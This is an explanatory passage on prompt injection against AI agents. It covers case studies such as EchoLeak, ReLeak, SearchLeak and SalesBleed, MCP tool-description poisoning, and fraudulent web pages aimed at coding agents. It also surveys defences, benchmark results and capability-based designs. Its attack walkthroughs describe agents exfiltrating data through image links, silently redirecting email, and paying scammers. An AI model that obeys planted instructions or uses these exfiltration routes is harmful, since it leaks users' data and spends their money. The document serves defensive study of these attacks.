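In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs showed that an outsider could obtain confidential company data by sending an employee an email. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, used the email to steer Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024. Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped the attack, because the employee was allowed to see the data.

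### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it first searches their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, then copies whatever looks relevant into the model's input. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. If the search picked out a hostile email, the attacker's text entered the same input as the company's documents.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. The planted text led Copilot to take sensitive details from its input and put them in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, without opening the email or clicking on anything.

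All three of Microsoft's safeguards along this route failed. A classifier, a model trained to recognise planted instructions, let the email through. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers missed this one. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched content from other sites on request. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the attack, reports that the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

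The attacker could obtain anything in the model's input, including earlier messages in the conversation and the documents Copilot had just retrieved. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that reaches protected files by running a more privileged program, which is close to Hardy's story. He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Willison (2025) saw no new pattern that needed a name. Ravia's definition does at least identify what Copilot lacked, which was a check outside the model on whether an outsider's email could influence what happened to internal data.

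Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software flaws. Ravia knew of no setting that would have let a company's administrators prevent the attack before the fix. Microsoft confirmed that the attack had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate in that companies were using the product every day, though only the researchers are known to have carried out the attack.

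### New ways out of Copilot

Eighteen months later the same laboratory, by then called Cato AI Labs, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed them on 3 December. Each began as EchoLeak did, with an outsider's email that Copilot retrieved while answering a legitimate question, and each got past Microsoft's classifier. As Tamilselvan (2026) explains in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft*, they differed in how the data left:

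- In the first, the data left through an image in Copilot's answer, as in EchoLeak. The browser's policy controlled what the browser loaded, but a trusted Microsoft service made a separate outside request that the policy did not cover.
- In the second, Copilot saved a generated file to the company's storage. One to eight minutes after the conversation ended, requests went to an outside address in the file, although nobody had opened it. The researchers thought an automated link inspection had probably sent them.
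- In the third, the data left through Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs on isolated machines. Microsoft's description of those machines rules out any network traffic, but code in the affected environment sent data straight to an outside server.

Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Cato knew of no affected customers.

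Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes Cato's researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells security products for AI and has an interest in that conclusion, but its findings support it. Microsoft had blocked the route EchoLeak used to send data out, yet an outsider's email could still steer the model. Blocking these routes one at a time works only if engineers know about every component that can send a request, including a link scanner that runs after the user has left.

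*SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis in June 2026, describes an attack on Copilot that needed no email in the victim's mailbox. The attack hid hostile text inside a link to Microsoft's own website. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot's search page treated the text as the employee's request and searched their mail, calendar and company files. The data again left through an image, this time relayed by Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A filter on Copilot's answers would have made the image harmless, but it acted only after the browser had requested the image.

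SearchLeak falls between direct and indirect prompt injection because an outsider wrote the text, but it reached the model in the place reserved for the user's own words. A defence that treats only retrieved documents as untrusted would therefore have accepted it as a genuine request. The search page needed to check whether the employee had typed the request, or at least ask them to confirm it before running it.

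The attacker could reach whatever the employee could, including emailed login codes, which might open accounts on other services. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it only 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers. Thailand's national computer emergency team described the attack as a research demonstration and knew of no active exploitation (ThaiCERT, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*).

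### Forms that anyone can fill in

Companies also build their own agents with products such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The security firm Capsule found that an outside attacker could steer a Copilot Studio agent by typing into a public form. The form text entered the model's input with nothing separating it from the operator's instructions. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that this text could override the agent's intended task and make it send data to the attacker's server. The agent had access to customer data in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing company files and lists.

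Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting. Claw Times also states that the patch did not fully stop data from leaving. SC Media's commentary *After the identity fix* claims more modestly that the patch blocked one route for data to leave but did not fix the underlying problem. Microsoft's own assessment, reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), lists an official fix and gives the flaw's status as "Not Exploited", which fits better with SC Media's claim.

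Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for agents that work with customer records. The hostile text came through a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce replied that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for actions agents take by email.

In June 2026 another firm, Zenity, reported to Salesforce that the same kind of form could still steer an Agentforce agent. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that the attacker did not need to log in. The agent processed the enquiry as part of its normal work, looked up company names and deal sizes, and leaked them through network traffic that Salesforce's control on outgoing links did not cover. Confirming emails would not have helped, because the data did not leave by email. Salesforce fixed the link control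 on 18 August, and Zenity published the attack in September as SalesBleed.

Some agents start work without any request from an employee. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a Copilot Studio agent that runs whenever an email arrives, a setup the consulting firm McKinsey had used for customer service. Anyone who knows the address can choose what the agent reads and when it runs. Microsoft released a fix for the reported attack within two months. According to an account on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, testing suggested that the fix relied mainly on a classifier. EchoLeak and ReLeak both got past classifiers of this kind.

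### Text that comes with a tool

In the Project X example, the model's first tool call depended only on text from the developer and the user, but this holds only if the developer wrote every tool description. Agents that use the Model Context Protocol often load tools from servers that other people run, and those servers supply the descriptions. The model reads these descriptions in full before it calls any tool.

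Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) reported two experiments with Cursor, a programming agent. In the first, the researchers connected Cursor to a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led the agent to read the user's private login keys and pass them to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog did not show everything the agent was about to send.

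In the second experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted email tool and put a false rule about sending email in the adding tool's description. When the user asked the agent to email one person, it sent the message to the researchers' address instead and did not mention the change in the conversation. The agent did not have to call the adding tool for the rule to take effect, because the tool's description was already in the model's input.

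The email tool worked correctly, and the user had permission to send mail. But the system had no boundary between tool suppliers, so the adding tool's supplier could set rules for using the email tool. This let the supplier use the agent's email access without having any of their own.

Invariant Labs recommended that software show users each tool's full description and fix the tool's version, so that a server cannot change the description after the user approves it. Fixing the version doesn't help if the description was hostile from the start, and a user may approve a long description without reading it. Invariant Labs also recommended controlling how data passes between servers, which directly addresses the missing boundary.

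These were laboratory tests with no victims. Microsoft warned about the same problem in mid-2026, using a scenario in which an attacker alters the description of an invoice-processing tool. According to Rankiteo's *Cursor, npm, Microsoft and Invariant Labs*, the agent then uses the user's permissions to forward unpaid invoices to an outside server during what looks like a routine task.

A program on the user's computer can also steer an agent. In July 2026 Manifold Security published an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that a user starts with a click. It did not check that the click came from the user, so another browser extension could start a task and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

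*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presents this as one of four attacks published over about ten days that share a single flaw. If so, the flaw is broad, since it includes an attack in which the extension planted no instructions. Claude carried out a task that its developers had built in, so a model that never obeyed a stranger's text would have behaved the same way. As in the Instagram takeovers, the missing check belonged in ordinary code.

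### The lethal trifecta

Most of these leaks come from a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. In his commentary on EchoLeak, he argues that any system with all three will have the same security problem. Zenity's researchers listed almost the same conditions for SalesBleed and warned that the pattern is not specific to Salesforce.

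| Attack | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider's email | The employee's mail, files and chats | An image in the answer |
| ReLeak | An outsider's email | Confidential data open to the employee | An image, a saved file or a program |
| SearchLeak | Text inside a link | The employee's mail, calendar and files | An image in the answer |
| Copilot Studio flaw | A public form | Customer data | A transmission to the attacker's server |
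| SalesBleed | A public sales form | Customer and sales records | Network traffic outside the link control |
| Invariant Labs' email test | Another tool's description | The user's outgoing messages | The trusted email tool |

The trifecta is useful to designers because removing any one part stops the leak without anyone having to judge whether a particular text is hostile. An operator could keep outsiders' email away from an agent that reads confidential files, or let the agent read both but block every way it could send data out.

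The last option is harder than it looks because a list of an agent's tools may not show every way data can leave. Copilot could not send email on its own, but EchoLeak put the data in the text of an answer, and the browser sent the data out when it displayed that answer. An operator who checks every tool call before it runs, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, also has to control what happens to the agent's replies and to the files it saves.

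Some attacks need only untrusted content and an agent with the power to change something. SC Media's commentary gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to summarize a document. Instructions hidden in the document lead the agent to replace a customer's email address with the attacker's and start a password reset. The agent has disclosed nothing at that point, so a rule against sending private data out would not stop the attack. The attacker can then take over the account, much as the Instagram attackers did by talking to Meta's assistant directly.

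Changes to an agent's memory are harder to classify. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* presents attacks on Copilot that leaked data and persisted through the assistant's stored memory. Microsoft has since patched the flaw (CVE-2026-24299). CoSnitch, an attack discovered by Varonis, combined malicious links with lasting changes to Copilot's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft patched that one too. An attacker with access to an agent's memory may not need a way to send data out until a later conversation.

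### Attacks found in use

Apart from the Instagram takeovers, the attacks mentioned so far in this section are researchers' demonstrations or hypothetical scenarios. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, reported by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, in which criminals planted instructions for AI agents on public websites. The criminals pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them, and put the instructions in parts of the pages that human visitors do not see.

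One site imitated the documentation for programming software. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment for the worthless key to the criminals' cryptocurrency wallet. An agent that followed these instructions would spend its user's money without leaking anything, so the scam falls outside the trifecta. It works only if the agent can pay without the user's approval.

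The other site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first. A wrong answer would be enough to send the user to the fake site, so the attackers needed neither private data nor a powerful tool.

Zscaler ran its own agent against both sites in a closed test environment, using 26 models. With four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, the agent made the fraudulent payment. Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when Zscaler gave them no trusted reference for the real one. No model made this mistake when it had the real site for comparison.

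Four of the 26 models, about 15%, fell for the scam. That percentage doesn't measure the share of agents in use that would fall for it, because Zscaler counted each model once, however many people use it, and tested all of them in a single agent. The two campaigns are only those its researchers found. Neither figure measures how many agents visited the sites or how many users lost money. Even so, criminals were developing tools for the method, as *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August.

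Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak or the Copilot Studio flaw, though the Instagram takeovers did have victims. Researchers found the Microsoft flaws and reported them privately, which probably prevented some harm. But a successful leak would also have been hard to notice, since in EchoLeak it consisted of one failed image and a request to a Microsoft service.

Counting entries in the public catalogue of flaws would not be a reliable measure either. The description reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) says only that an attacker without a login could view sensitive information over a network, so someone searching the catalogue for prompt injection would miss this entry.

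## Can training and filtering make the model ignore planted instructions?

Training and filtering can make planted instructions fail far more often, but no published test shows that they fail every time. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, mark outside text for the model, and screen that text with separate classifiers. These methods all leave trusted and untrusted text in one sequence, so they can reduce the chance that the agent follows a planted instruction but cannot eliminate it. For some defences, testers have measured attack success rates from about 1% to over 95%, depending on how hard they tried.

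### Training, marking and screening

Many developers train their models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the operator's system message outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. In one common method, a developer takes a task that the model completes correctly, plants a hostile instruction in one of the tool results, and trains the model to act as it did before. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

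−Σₜ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action the model took at step *t* without the hostile text, *H*′ₜ is the conversation up to that step including the hostile text, and *π* is the probability the model gives that action. The quantity falls as the model becomes more likely to repeat its original actions despite the hostile text.

StruQ, an early defence, uses this method. SecAlign instead trains the model to prefer responses that serve the user over responses that serve the attacker. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions in a simulated workplace and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

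That reward has two conditions because refusing isn't enough. In a *jailbreak*, the user asks for something harmful, and the model can decline. But an agent summarizing emails about Project X has to ignore the hostile sentence and still use the rest of the message.

Marking changes the model's input but not its weights. In its survey of existing defences, *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Spotlighting, which puts delimiters around untrusted text or encodes it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. Both methods require few resources, but they rely on the model to treat the untrusted text as data rather than instructions.

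A classifier screens text before the agent's model reads it, or screens the model's answer afterwards. Operators can add one to almost any agent. Most classifiers are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Some only flag a document, while others locate the suspicious passage so that another program can delete just that part. A classifier can also mistakenly flag harmless requests from outsiders, such as a client's email asking for a meeting.

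Two detectors infer the presence of planted instructions from a model's behavior. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text, and treats a failure as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, the outside text probably prompted them.

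### AgentDojo and its measures

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built for the purpose. It has four environments: an office with email, a calendar and stored files; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives

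40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases.

The benchmark has since grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

In a typical office case, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code. The hostile text is somewhere an outsider could plausibly write to, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox and calendar. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

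They report three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

A low attack success rate means little without the utility figures, because an agent that stopped working whenever it received an email would be very hard to attack through email. A model can also appear resistant because it is incompetent. In the original tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

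### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses text written without seeing how the defence responds. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place, observes what the agent does, and revises the text. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks. Many papers nevertheless continued to report results against fixed sets of attacks.

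In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions showed how misleading those results had been. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Ten of the twelve were aimed mainly at prompt injection:

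| Defence | Method | Outcome under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% success |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% success for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% success |
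| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Second run | 95% success |

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks and did no better. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo's own collection had been far less successful, working as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

These figures do not measure the chance that a single hostile email will work. The attackers had ample computing power and could keep revising their text, and when attacking the classifiers they also saw the detector's confidence score. A stranger emailing a company gets no such feedback, but an attacker who can subscribe to the same product can practise on their own account first. Keeping the defence secret also gave limited protection, since attackers who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time.

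Nasr and colleagues tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does show that a defence's success against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that it will stop someone who is actively trying to get past it.

### What developers report for current models

AI companies now train against much stronger attacks than those early defences did. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used the injections it generated to train GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red learned by playing against defending models that improved alongside it. It found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, The Decoder reported. In a comparison from Nasr and colleagues' study a year earlier, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

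Developers publish their results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to an August 2026 update covered in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks.

OpenAI published the next generation's card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. GPT-6 Sol serves ChatGPT's paying customers and GPT-6 Luna its free users. According to 鲍's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the card reports that Sol's resistance was 99.99% in tests of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% in tests of indirect injection. Luna's was 99.79% and 95.80%, respectively.

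If the indirect scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 2.9% of indirect attacks still succeeded against Sol and 4.2% against Luna. Sol's rate is a modest improvement on GPT-5.6. Luna's is worse than the 2.94% that TechRepublic gives for GPT-5.6 Luna, although the two are comparable only if OpenAI kept the test the same. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is clearer. These models almost never let a user override the operator, but they sometimes follow instructions in a document, which is how EchoLeak and ReLeak worked.

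OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. It later published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

Anthropic's results have also improved. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. According to a summary of the card by the firm Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages come from different tests, so they can't show whose models are safer. They also don't measure the probability of a breach in a working product, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's figures.

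### When more attacks make worse training

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them. A high score may therefore show that a model has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular, and an attacker using other methods could succeed more often. Experiments by He and colleagues, published in November 2026, give some reason for concern.

They ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of each model on each collection and tested them on 40 AgentDojo cases, using one fixed and two adaptive attacks that the models had not met in training. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack did best:

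| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's larger collection | Trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying clean actions | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying clean actions | 12.5% | 15.0% |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. But with only 40 cases, each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so three of the four gaps amount to one or two cases. Only the first gap is large, at 19 cases against 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose cases in which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment shows that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, though not that more examples generally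 do harm.

He and colleagues think the attack programs kept reusing a few strategies. Both programs receive a reward for varied wording, which they can achieve by rephrasing the same trick or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of such rewordings might learn to resist one trick and little else. To test this, the researchers sorted the attacks by strategy and measured how well each collection explained a set of unfamiliar attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early.

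Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack program an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new strategy, and it raised that score to about 0.6. Adaptive attacks then succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 cases on the three models tested. That is much better than the results in the table, but still far from zero.

Training can also make an agent less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before training, but about 16% after learning to copy clean actions, whichever collection it had trained on. According to He and colleagues, such models may learn to give up when harmless text contains a command. Some of Llama's apparent resistance may therefore have come from doing less. PIPETTE avoided this on Qwen3-4B, which completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before training and 64.95% after.

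### What happens when the attacker tries again

Most of these rates don't account for how many attempts an attacker can make. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an adaptive attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, in coding environments. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

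1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ

This gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, so the attempts were not independent. When one attempt fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

One possible reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the test scenarios and no chance in the rest. The probability of at least one success would then be about 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, which nearly matches all three measurements. Other explanations could fit three numbers equally well.

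Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure probability as rising toward certainty, but on the simple model above it would level off at 63%. That would hardly reassure an operator, who doesn't know in advance which of the agent's tasks are vulnerable, and another attacker might succeed on the tasks where this one always failed.

Newer models have lower attack success rates, but the number of attempts still matters. Digital Applied's figure of 0.41% comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the defence is very strong. If it is the share of all attempts that worked, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be somewhat lower if the attempts were correlated.

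A single hostile document can also influence the agent more than once, because its text stays in the conversation while the agent works. Wen and colleagues measured this with an undefended agent on AgentDojo. In tasks that took four rounds, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the hostile text arrived in the first round, 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and never in the last. When the text arrives early, there is also more of the task left to redirect.

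### The case for an imperfect layer

Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Developers who train models to resist it are trying to make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. An attack that needs hundreds of attempts takes more effort than one that succeeds the first time, and it gives the operator more chances to notice it.

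Much of the hostile text on the internet is also cruder than the adaptive attacks researchers design. The fake documentation site that Zscaler found fooled only four of 26 models, so an operator using one of the others would probably not have lost money. Even Nasr and colleagues, whose results are the strongest evidence against classifiers, consider them useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

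Defenders also argue that no single layer has to be perfect, but multiplying the layers' failure rates gives too hopeful an estimate of their combined protection. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of hostile emails and the model follows 5% of those it receives. If the two failures are independent, only 0.5% of the emails succeed. But the same wording may get past both, and an adaptive attacker will look for wording that does. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

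A model that resists planted instructions also helps where a permission check can't, as when a hostile email only tries to distort the report on Project X. For actions that a check can block, the acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm one successful attack could do. An operator might tolerate a 3% rate in an agent that drafts replies for an employee to review, but that rate would be reckless in an agent that reads email from anyone and can send payments on its own.

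## What does capability-based security change?

Capability-based security limits what an agent can do after it reads a hostile email. To use a resource, a program must present a *capability*, the kind of reference Hardy preferred, which names the resource and permits its use. Programs can't forge capabilities, so a program without the right one can't request the resource.

An email agent built with capability-based security can't access anything outside its task, no matter how much an attacker steers it. But the attacker can still influence how the agent uses the references it holds.

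### Capabilities and access lists

The usual alternative is an *access-control list*, a record, kept with each resource, of who may use it and how. Miller and colleagues compare the two approaches using a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. Alice's row might show that she can read the password file and write to one other file. An access-control list stores one column alongside the file it describes. A capability system stores the rows, giving each program a set of references to the things it may use.

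Miller and colleagues call it a myth that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. Many people had concluded this because both hold the same entries in a table of permissions, but the table doesn't show how a program asks for a file. An access list keeps the file's name separate from the permission to use it, while a capability combines them.

Access lists also tend to be coarse. Someone has to keep each list up to date, so in practice it contains user accounts, which rarely change. Every program a person starts therefore gets all of that person's permissions. A capability system can give each running program a smaller set of permissions, so an agent could have less access than its user, and different access for each task.

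### Hardy's remedy

In Hardy's remedy, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file and receives another from the customer for the debugging output. It writes using these capabilities instead of file names, so the operating system never looks up what the compiler may write to, and the compiler has no ambient authority. Customers can still send output to any file they have the right to change.

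Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. He reports that finished capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems that used access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. His employer made one of those capability systems, KeyKOS, so he was not a neutral judge.

### Why access lists can't separate a deputy's masters

In a reply to Miller (2026) in the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Alan Karp wrote that "a confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." An access list can't detect this, even with added conditions, because the compiler's request looks the same whether an engineer or a customer chose the file.

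OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises companies that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, so security teams should check whom the agent is acting for.

Karp also argues that *least privilege*, giving a program only the permissions it needs, solves a different problem. Hardy's story supports him. Suppose Tymshare had let the compiler write to the statistics file but to nothing else in that directory. The billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have ruined the statistics by sending debugging output to that file.

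A deputy can still misuse the capabilities it holds. Miller and colleagues warn that a program can hold several capabilities and try each one until something works, which recreates the confused deputy problem. The program has to keep track of what each capability is for, and an agent steered by a hostile email may fail to do that.

### Can anyone contain or withdraw a capability?

Critics have argued that capabilities spread uncontrollably because any program that holds one can pass it on. Miller and colleagues reply that in most real capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact. For example, an administrator can keep a secret file from Bob by making sure that no program with access to the file has a path to Bob.

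Nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data. This blocks an influential attack, published in 1984, that seemed to show capability systems couldn't stop secrets from leaking to programs with lower clearance. In the attack, a program with low clearance saved a capability in shared memory as ordinary data, and a program with high clearance picked it up and used it to pass secrets down.

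Access granted through a capability can be revoked, contrary to another objection. Suppose Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file. She can give him a capability for a small forwarding program that passes his requests to the file, and keep a second capability that switches the forwarder off. Once she switches it off, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer gives access to the file, either to him or to anyone he shared it with.

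The 1984 attack suggests that the software around an agent's language model should hold the capabilities and let the model request their use. The model reads and writes only text, so if a capability appeared in its conversation as a secret string, a hostile email could induce the model to send that string to the attacker.

### The email agent with two references

In an ordinary deployment, the Project X agent can read the user's whole mailbox and send mail to any address. In a capability design, the software would hold two references for this task, one to read emails about Project X and one to email the manager. The tool for emailing the manager would have no recipient field, so the model would choose only the text and when to send it.

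| What the hostile email asks for | Whole mailbox and general sending | Two references |
|---|---|---|
| Send a private message to an outsider | Possible | Blocked, since the agent can't reach the message or the outsider |
| Send a Project X email to an outsider | Possible | Blocked, since the agent can't reach the outsider |
| Show the manager a Project X email meant only for the user | Possible | Possible |
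| Send the manager many messages | Possible | Possible, unless the reference limits the number of uses |
| Give the manager a false account of the project | Possible | Possible |

Software also has to identify which emails are about Project X. If it relies on the subject line, an attacker can get a message to the agent by putting the project's name there.

Most current designs only approximate this. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) present CapScope, a permission system for programming agents, in *Authority Is Not a String* and acknowledge that it is not a true capability system. The model still names files in text, and the software looks up whether that agent may use them. CapScope does borrow the idea of small, separate sets of permissions. It sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before any agent reads the project's files, then gives each sub-agent only some of those permissions.

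Suppose one sub-agent runs a project's tests and another fixes the code. An attacker who tampers with the test results could insert an instruction to change a key that protects user logins. A single policy for the whole task has to allow code edits, because the fix requires them. With separate permissions, the sub-agent that reads the test results can't edit anything.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small repair tasks, with 75 attacked runs for each arrangement. The attacker's action went through in 47 runs without restrictions, 33 with a single policy written for the task, and 3 with CapScope. The agents completed 72 repairs without restrictions and 68 under each of the other two arrangements. All three successful attacks on CapScope came through an instruction file that the coordinating agent usually reads. That agent also proposes the other agents' permissions, so an attacker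 who steers it may influence which permissions they receive, within the limit for the task.

CaMeL, a two-model design, also uses the word "capability", but for tags that record where a piece of data came from and who may read it.

### Progent's rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against written rules. Each rule allows or forbids a particular tool, depending on the arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to the user. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. It can be added to an existing agent without rebuilding it. However, it doesn't narrow the agent's credentials, so a call that gets past the rules has the full access those credentials give.

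A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. In the example that Shi and colleagues give, the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. At first the rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow reading mail, looking up the account and posting messages.
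3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule to that name.
4. A hostile email asks the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

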